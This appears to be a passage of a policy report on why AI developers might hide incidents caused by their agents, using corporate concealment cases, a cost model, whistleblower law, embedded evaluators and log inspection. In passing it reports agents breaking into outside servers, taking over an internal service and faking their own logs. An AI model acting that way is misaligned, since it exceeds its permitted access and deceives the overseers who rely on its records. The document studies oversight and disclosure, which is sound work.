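Since December 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. Merken and Scarcella explain that the period starts when the company decides the incident is material to investors, and that the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The company has to make that decision without unreasonable delay, so it can't postpone the deadline by putting off the decision.

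The rule covers the company's own systems, so it is poorly suited to incidents that a developer's agents cause elsewhere. When agents took over one of OpenAI's internal services in June, a listed company in its position would have had to consider whether the takeover was material. The break-in at Hugging Face compromised another company's systems. OpenAI is privately held, so the rule didn't apply to it in either case. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, but the Gemini break-ins took place on other companies' servers and would hardly have changed Alphabet's value. Missing the four-day deadline isn't automatically securities fraud either, because the SEC gave late filers limited protection from that claim, though the protection doesn't cover misleading statements to investors.

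In 2014 hackers stole data from more than 500 million Yahoo accounts. Yahoo's security staff knew within days, but the company did not tell investors until September 2016, when Verizon was already buying its main business. Verizon cut the purchase price by $350 million after this breach and a larger one came to light. In 2018 the SEC fined what remained of Yahoo $35 million for failing to tell investors. The price cut was ten times the fine, although part of the cut must have been for the breaches themselves rather than for concealing them.

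### Cruise: an incomplete account

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff described the crash to federal road safety officials the next day without mentioning the dragging, and the company's first written reports left it out too. More than 100 employees already knew, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to review its response. The firm found that staff had meant to show a video of the crash rather than describe the dragging, but that a bad internet connection had disrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits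 on 24 October, three weeks after the crash.

The law firm didn't find that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid trial. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, bringing the total to about $2.1 million. The other consequences were far greater. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Competition and cost also contributed to General Motors' decision, so it can't be attributed entirely to Cruise's failure to mention the dragging.

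For AI developers, the closest parallel is a report that is accurate but incomplete. OpenAI's public account of the Medicare incident omitted the test file its agent had written to the server, though OpenAI had told the agency about it. If its notice to the agency had also omitted the file, the case would have looked much more like Cruise's. Cruise needed a permit, so California could take its taxis off the road within weeks. No US authority licenses the training of a frontier model, so a regulator can't respond to a false report by withdrawing permission. The Cruise crash also happened on a public street with police present, which made the truth unusually hard to conceal.

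### Uber: a security chief's conviction

In November 2016 hackers emailed Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, to say they had got into the company's data. They had taken records of 57 million users and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it ten days before the email. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 without telling the FTC. It made the payment through a programme that normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and the hackers signed agreements that falsely said they had taken no data.

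A new chief executive took over in 2017, looked into the payment and disclosed the breach that November. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Federal prosecutors agreed not to charge the company, partly because the new management had come forward, but they did charge Sullivan. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and of misprision, which means actively hiding a felony that someone else committed. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

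The basis for the obstruction conviction applies almost directly to AI. The conviction depended on the FTC already investigating related matters, not on a law requiring Uber to report the breach to the FTC. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents. An employee of either company who now hid a relevant incident from the FTC would risk the same charge, even if no AI law covered the incident.

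Misprision is a worse fit, because it requires that somebody committed the original felony. At Uber, the hackers did. Fischer and Presta point out that the federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the access. If that argument fails, there is no felony to hide. Nobody may then be criminally responsible for what the agent did, even though a person who lied to investigators about it is. Hiding a break-in also takes a human decision, even when the break-in itself did not, and such decisions are usually recorded in emails.

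### Gree: failing to report as a crime

Gree, a Chinese appliance maker, sold dehumidifiers in the US that could overheat and catch fire. US law requires companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Prosecutors said two executives of Gree's US business, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, knew of the danger by September 2012 and withheld the information for at least six months while the company kept selling the machines. Customers had been complaining of fires. Gree recalled more than two million dehumidifiers in September 2013, and the government has linked the recalled models to more than 450 fires.

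Gree paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016. In 2021 it agreed to pay $91 million to resolve the first criminal case against a company for failing to report under this law, and its US subsidiary pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Chu and Loh in 2023, and in 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison.

Gree is the most useful precedent for a legislator because failing to report was itself the crime, even if no investigation was under way and nobody lied. No US state AI law works like this. An executive who knowingly let SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline pass would expose the company to a fine but face no personal penalty under the Act. But anyone can recognise a machine that catches fire as a hazard, and safety officials have decades of practice in deciding which defects count. Prison for failing to report an AI incident would be much harder to justify while lawyers still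 dispute what counts as one, and careful staff might respond by reporting everything or by avoiding jobs in which they would have to decide what to report.

### When hiding an incident pays

A simple inequality shows how these costs compare. If a developer discloses, it bears a cost C in bad publicity, lost customers and legal claims. If it hides the incident, outsiders find out with probability p, and it then pays a fine F and suffers a further loss R. The expected cost of hiding is p(F + R), so concealment pays when

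p(F + R) < C.

In the table, C, R and the company's turnover of $20 billion are invented. The fines are the legal maximums, including the ones New York dropped.

| Situation | F | R | C | Concealment stops paying when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's fine alone | $1m | 0 | $50m | Never |
| New York's fine for a repeat violation | $3m | 0 | $50m | Never |
| New York's original fine for a repeat violation | $30m | 0 | $50m | Never |
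| The EU's fine alone | $600m | 0 | $50m | 8.3% |
| California's fine and a loss of trust | $1m | $400m | $50m | 12.5% |
| The same, with a safe harbour | $1m | $400m | $10m | 2.5% |
| The EU's fine and a loss of trust | $600m | $400m | $50m | 5% |
| The same, with a safe harbour | $600m | $400m | $10m | 1% |

A $1 million fine doesn't deter concealment by itself, even if discovery is certain, because the developer would rather pay $1 million than lose $50 million by disclosing. In the fifth row, nearly all the deterrence comes from R. Tripling the fine there to New York's $3 million moves the line only from 12.5% to 12.4%. Lowering it to 5% through the fine alone would take $600 million, which is what the EU has. A safe harbour that cuts C to $10 million would lower the line further, and the state wouldn't have to collect anything. But a safe harbour can only reduce the legal part of C,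 so it can't cut C to $10 million if most of the $50 million is embarrassment.

California's suit against OpenAI suggests another way a developer could face a large fine. At $2,500 each, 20,000 violations would total $50 million. A court could easily find that many if it counted each misled customer as a violation, but almost certainly not if it counted each misleading statement.

By the same inequality, punishing incidents harshly can encourage concealment. Suppose the law adds $100 million of liability for the incident itself, however it comes to light. Disclosure would then cost $150 million and exposure $501 million, so the threshold in the fifth row would rise from 12.5% to about 30%, and more developers would gain from hiding. A legislature that increases liability for what agents do therefore also has to increase the penalty for concealment or protect developers that report.

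### What the arithmetic leaves out

When outsiders expose a developer, it usually suffers the original bad publicity too, only later. If R doesn't already include that harm, the developer incurs C as well, and the line in the fifth row falls from 12.5% to 11.1%. In the first row it falls from "never" to 98%, which is still too high to be a useful deterrent. The table errs in the other direction by assuming the maximum fine every time. If the Commission fined only half of the offenders it discovered, the EU's 8.3% would become 16.7%.

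When a newspaper or a prosecutor finds one hidden incident, people start searching for others, so a company hiding 50 risks much more than the loss from one. But each incident a developer hides also gives it more reason to hide the next, since one honest report might start the same search. The model leaves out both effects because it treats each incident as a separate decision. It also treats p as fixed, although a developer can lower p by deleting its logs, which is a much more serious crime.

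The inequality doesn't include the victims' losses. If hiding an incident saves the developer $40 million and costs other people $500 million because nobody warned them, the inequality still favours hiding it.

Finally, the people who decide whether a company discloses have their own p, F and R. A manager whose bonus depends on next month's launch may hide an incident that the company would do better to disclose, and may have left before anyone finds out. A lawyer who remembers Sullivan may insist on disclosure when the company would gain by silence. Cruise and Uber survived their fines comfortably, but the heaviest penalties in the Gree case fell on two executives. Of the penalties discussed here, a prison sentence is the only one that a rich developer can't take on for an employee.

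## How a concealed incident would be discovered

The employees who would have to keep quiet about a hidden incident are also best placed to expose it. An engineer who has read an agent's transcripts may know what it did, when the company found out and who decided to say nothing. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew before regulators did that one of the company's robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian. But employees can't reveal an incident that nobody noticed, and someone who speaks out may struggle to find another job because there are only a few leading laboratories.

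### Whistleblower law

SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to correct the problem. They need reasonable grounds but don't have to be right. The developer may not retaliate or enforce a contract that forbids the disclosure. An older state law protects any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a manager.

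These protections are weakest for incidents that the reporting laws don't cover. For example, an OpenAI engineer who saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026 might have thought the company should tell someone. If the event fell below California's reporting threshold, the company broke no reporting rule by keeping quiet, and the engineer would have had trouble pointing to a catastrophic danger. For a report to the state to be protected, the engineer would have needed to suspect another violation, such as a misleading public statement. Neither law lists journalists, or the company whose systems an agent has entered, among the people an employee may safely tell. An Illinois provision that takes effect in 2027 names no recipients, so it may protect disclosure to the press.

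Federal law has no general protection for AI whistleblowers, but securities law covers some of them. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and it forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting it. These rules apply to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, an unlisted energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up such rewards. The scheme covers an incident only if it suggests a securities violation. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect reports of security weaknesses and public dangers as well as lawbreaking, but the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

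The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and an employer that dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. Whistleblowers can report straight to an authority, and the AI Office has an online channel for this. They can also go public if the authority doesn't act in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but probably couldn't rely on the directive if a Californian employer retaliated.

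Contracts can deter people from speaking out even where a court wouldn't enforce them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Federal law gives immunity to anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but few people will risk most of their savings to test that protection.

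OpenAI staff can ask the company to publish a case and can appeal to senior leadership, but the company decides. SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who used it and a quarterly report to officers and directors. A company can still fail to act on a complaint, but the channel creates a dated record of what the leadership knew, which would matter a great deal to a later investigator.

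### Victims, researchers and government testers

A victim may discover a concealed incident by reading its own logs, which the developer can't prevent. Hugging Face caught an intruder this way, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing. A victim may also check too late. A small firm may delete its logs after 30 or 90 days, and OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal arrived 83 days after the access. A victim that does notice may keep quiet to protect its reputation.

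Independent researchers found the wiki and RubyGems activity because it left public traces. They can't lawfully search private servers for signs of an agent, so they would probably have missed the Medicare incident.

Government evaluators can see what a model does in their own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in July, but they cannot routinely see what happens inside a laboratory. They also may not get access to the model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing.

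### Tracing an agent to its developer

Even a victim with excellent logs may not know whom to contact. A server records the network address that a request came from, and the address usually identifies only the company that owns the connection or rents out the machine. If the agent acted through somebody else's account, tracing the account leads only to another victim. Recognising the model wouldn't reveal who was running it either, since thousands of customers may be using the same one, and anybody can run an open-weight model.

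Signed requests are one partial answer. The operator's software attaches a cryptographic signature to everything the agent sends, and a website checks it against a key the operator has published. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025. This works when an agent reaches the internet by its intended route, but if it finds another way, its requests will probably be unsigned.

Better attribution therefore needs records from equipment that the agent doesn't control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) advises developers to send any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, and to provide a channel through which affected outsiders can contact them. With both in place, a victim could send the times and addresses from its logs, and the developer could check them against the gateway's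 records. A company in Hugging Face's position could have sent that request to every leading laboratory in an afternoon.

The developer could ignore the question, but a law could require it to search and reply within a few days. A knowingly false "no" would then be much easier to punish than a failure to report, because the developer could hardly claim that it hadn't thought the incident reportable.

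Cloud hosts could help trace agents that run on rented machines. In 2023 GovAI published a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government make sure providers of computing power know who their customers are. Such records would connect a server to whoever paid for it, unless the agent was using a stolen account or the developer's own data centre. More logging also reduces privacy, because more companies hold detailed records of what people's agents do.

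### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator working inside the company can examine training runs, models that only staff use, and how people respond to alarms.

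In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Their duties would include reporting incidents, according to the pledge as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). The company cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

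METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about them, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the full report because the missing material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

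That report was about the pace of research, so it doesn't directly show how Anthropic would treat a finding about an incident. Commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that an agent entered somebody's server. But an account of why it happened during training could easily contain the same kind of commercial secrets.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

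| Assessor and host | Scope | Limits on publication | Who gets the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with broad access to internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | The public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | The public, in two reports |
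| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models | The public, and in full a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that its monitors may have missed | OpenAI can request redactions | — |
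| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | OpenAI can request redactions | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons published |

All four OpenAI agreements are narrower than METR's agreement with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for periods of "responsible disclosure", in which the company can ask an assessor to delay publication. A short delay makes sense while a security flaw is unfixed, but it leaves victims without a warning for longer unless somebody notifies them separately.

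*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce's staff will see many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, so they could well come across an unreported incident. If the incident involved an internal-only model, as the Hugging Face break-in mostly did, Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board but couldn't publish the results.

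The rules on how Apollo talks to OpenAI staff are the most serious obstacle to finding what managers have hidden. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this condition and its main safeguard, that Apollo may tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

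An employee who wanted to reveal a hidden incident would therefore do better to go to a lawyer than to an assessor. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff would presumably discuss such an incident. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, though having an outside team read transcripts is still considerably better than having no outside team at all.

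An assessor that finds a concealed incident apparently has no duty to tell a regulator. Amodei's pledge that evaluators would "report incidents" doesn't name a recipient. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its published terms describe no further step. It is less clear whether an assessor *may* go to a regulator. SB 53's protection for covered employees applies to the developer's own staff. Federal law would protect a confidential report of suspected lawbreaking, but it wouldn't require the developer to work with the assessor again.

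Financial auditors have a firmer rule. If an auditor of a listed US company finds a material illegal act and management doesn't deal with it, the auditor must tell the board, which has one business day to tell the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, whether or not it resigns. A similar rule for AI assessors would need to define which incidents count, and developers might respond by granting less access, which is a good reason to make access compulsory too.

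The outside assessors' independence is the other weak point. Gyges argues that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one conflict of interest, but OpenAI still approves the people Transluce sends.

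### Logs, root causes and subpoenas

An investigator who arrives months later depends on the records the developer kept. The federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs, which matter because agents in the July incident faked parts of their logs.

In a common design, the log sits on a separate machine, and each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it. Changing an old entry breaks every code that follows. If the developer also gave the latest code to an outsider every day, it couldn't quietly rewrite its records, and the code would reveal nothing about their contents. This doesn't help if the system never recorded an event or the developer deletes the whole log, so a retention rule has to specify what developers must record and how long they must keep it.

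A root-cause analysis examines why the controls failed as well as what the agent did. For the July incident, it would cover why the on-call staff let the test continue after the 27 June alert. An after-action report then sets out the timeline, the decisions and the repairs. Hoefer expects evaluators, insurers and standards bodies to use such records to learn which precautions work. The timeline is also the best evidence of concealment, because it shows when each person knew about the incident.

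Companies often try to keep incident reports out of court by having their lawyers commission them, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an outside firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed the report for business reasons anyway. A law that required every developer to write an after-action report would make it harder for them to argue that a report was written only for a lawsuit.

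Regulators can make a company hand over documents, but usually only once they have a reason to ask. By questioning OpenAI, California learned of far more losses of control than the company had published, though the state complains that its subpoenas produced mostly public material. The European Commission can go further under the AI Act. If a provider's documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. It can fine a provider that refuses.

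### The incentive not to look

None of these powers makes a developer search its own logs, and a developer can't report what it hasn't detected. Suppose 20 of a million test runs each contain one reportable incident. A company that reviews a random 1% of the runs has about an 82% chance of finding none of them (0.99 to the 20th power). It can then truthfully say that it knows of no incidents, while a rival that reviews every run finds all 20 and has to explain them.

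Most reporting deadlines start only once the developer knows of an incident, so a company can benefit from not looking for incidents. US health privacy law handles this better by treating a breach as discovered on the first day the company would have known about it with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule for AI, the 72 days that Anthropic took to find the false murder tip might have counted against it if a court thought a diligent company would have read the logs sooner.

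Banking law goes further by punishing banks that fail to monitor. US banks must check transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate monitoring programme, among other offences, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transactions by volume unmonitored over six years. Regulators could judge the bank's effort because banks have had decades to work out what adequate monitoring is. AI has no such standard yet, so a first rule might have to be crude, such as requiring an automated review, within a week, of every agent run with internet access.

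### Should inspection replace self-reporting?

If developers can avoid looking for incidents and employees risk their careers by reporting them, inspectors with access to the logs could be an alternative to relying on either. An inspector could find an incident even if the company had not recognised it, had misclassified it or was unwilling to admit it. With Anthropic's search tools, an inspector could presumably have found its three break-ins as quickly as the company did in July.

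In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to checking for unreported incidents, because whether an agent entered someone else's server is a much simpler factual question.

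The number of runs is a bigger difficulty for incident inspectors. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. An inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of them, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Inspectors therefore have to search automatically, which means relying on the developer's systems and often its models. They also have to know what to search for, or they will miss incidents, as Anthropic's July review missed the first visa application.

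Inspection is also slow, and its scope is easy to limit. A victim needs a warning within hours or days, and a team that visits for six weeks can't provide one during the rest of the year. From 2028 Illinois will require every large frontier developer to have an independent audit each year and to give the auditor whatever they reasonably need. But the audit covers the law's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency reports, not the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section. An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework without checking whether it had reported every incident it should have. Small firms that run downloaded models would not be inspected.

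Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside large banks suggests a way to combine the two methods. American banks still have to report suspicious transactions themselves, normally within 30 days of detecting them, and examiners then test a sample of transactions to see whether the bank missed any. The same division of labour would suit AI. Developers would report promptly because they see incidents first, and inspectors would search the logs for any they left out. Bank examiners, though, work for the government, and a bank can't choose them, limit their access to its staff or edit what they tell the regulator.
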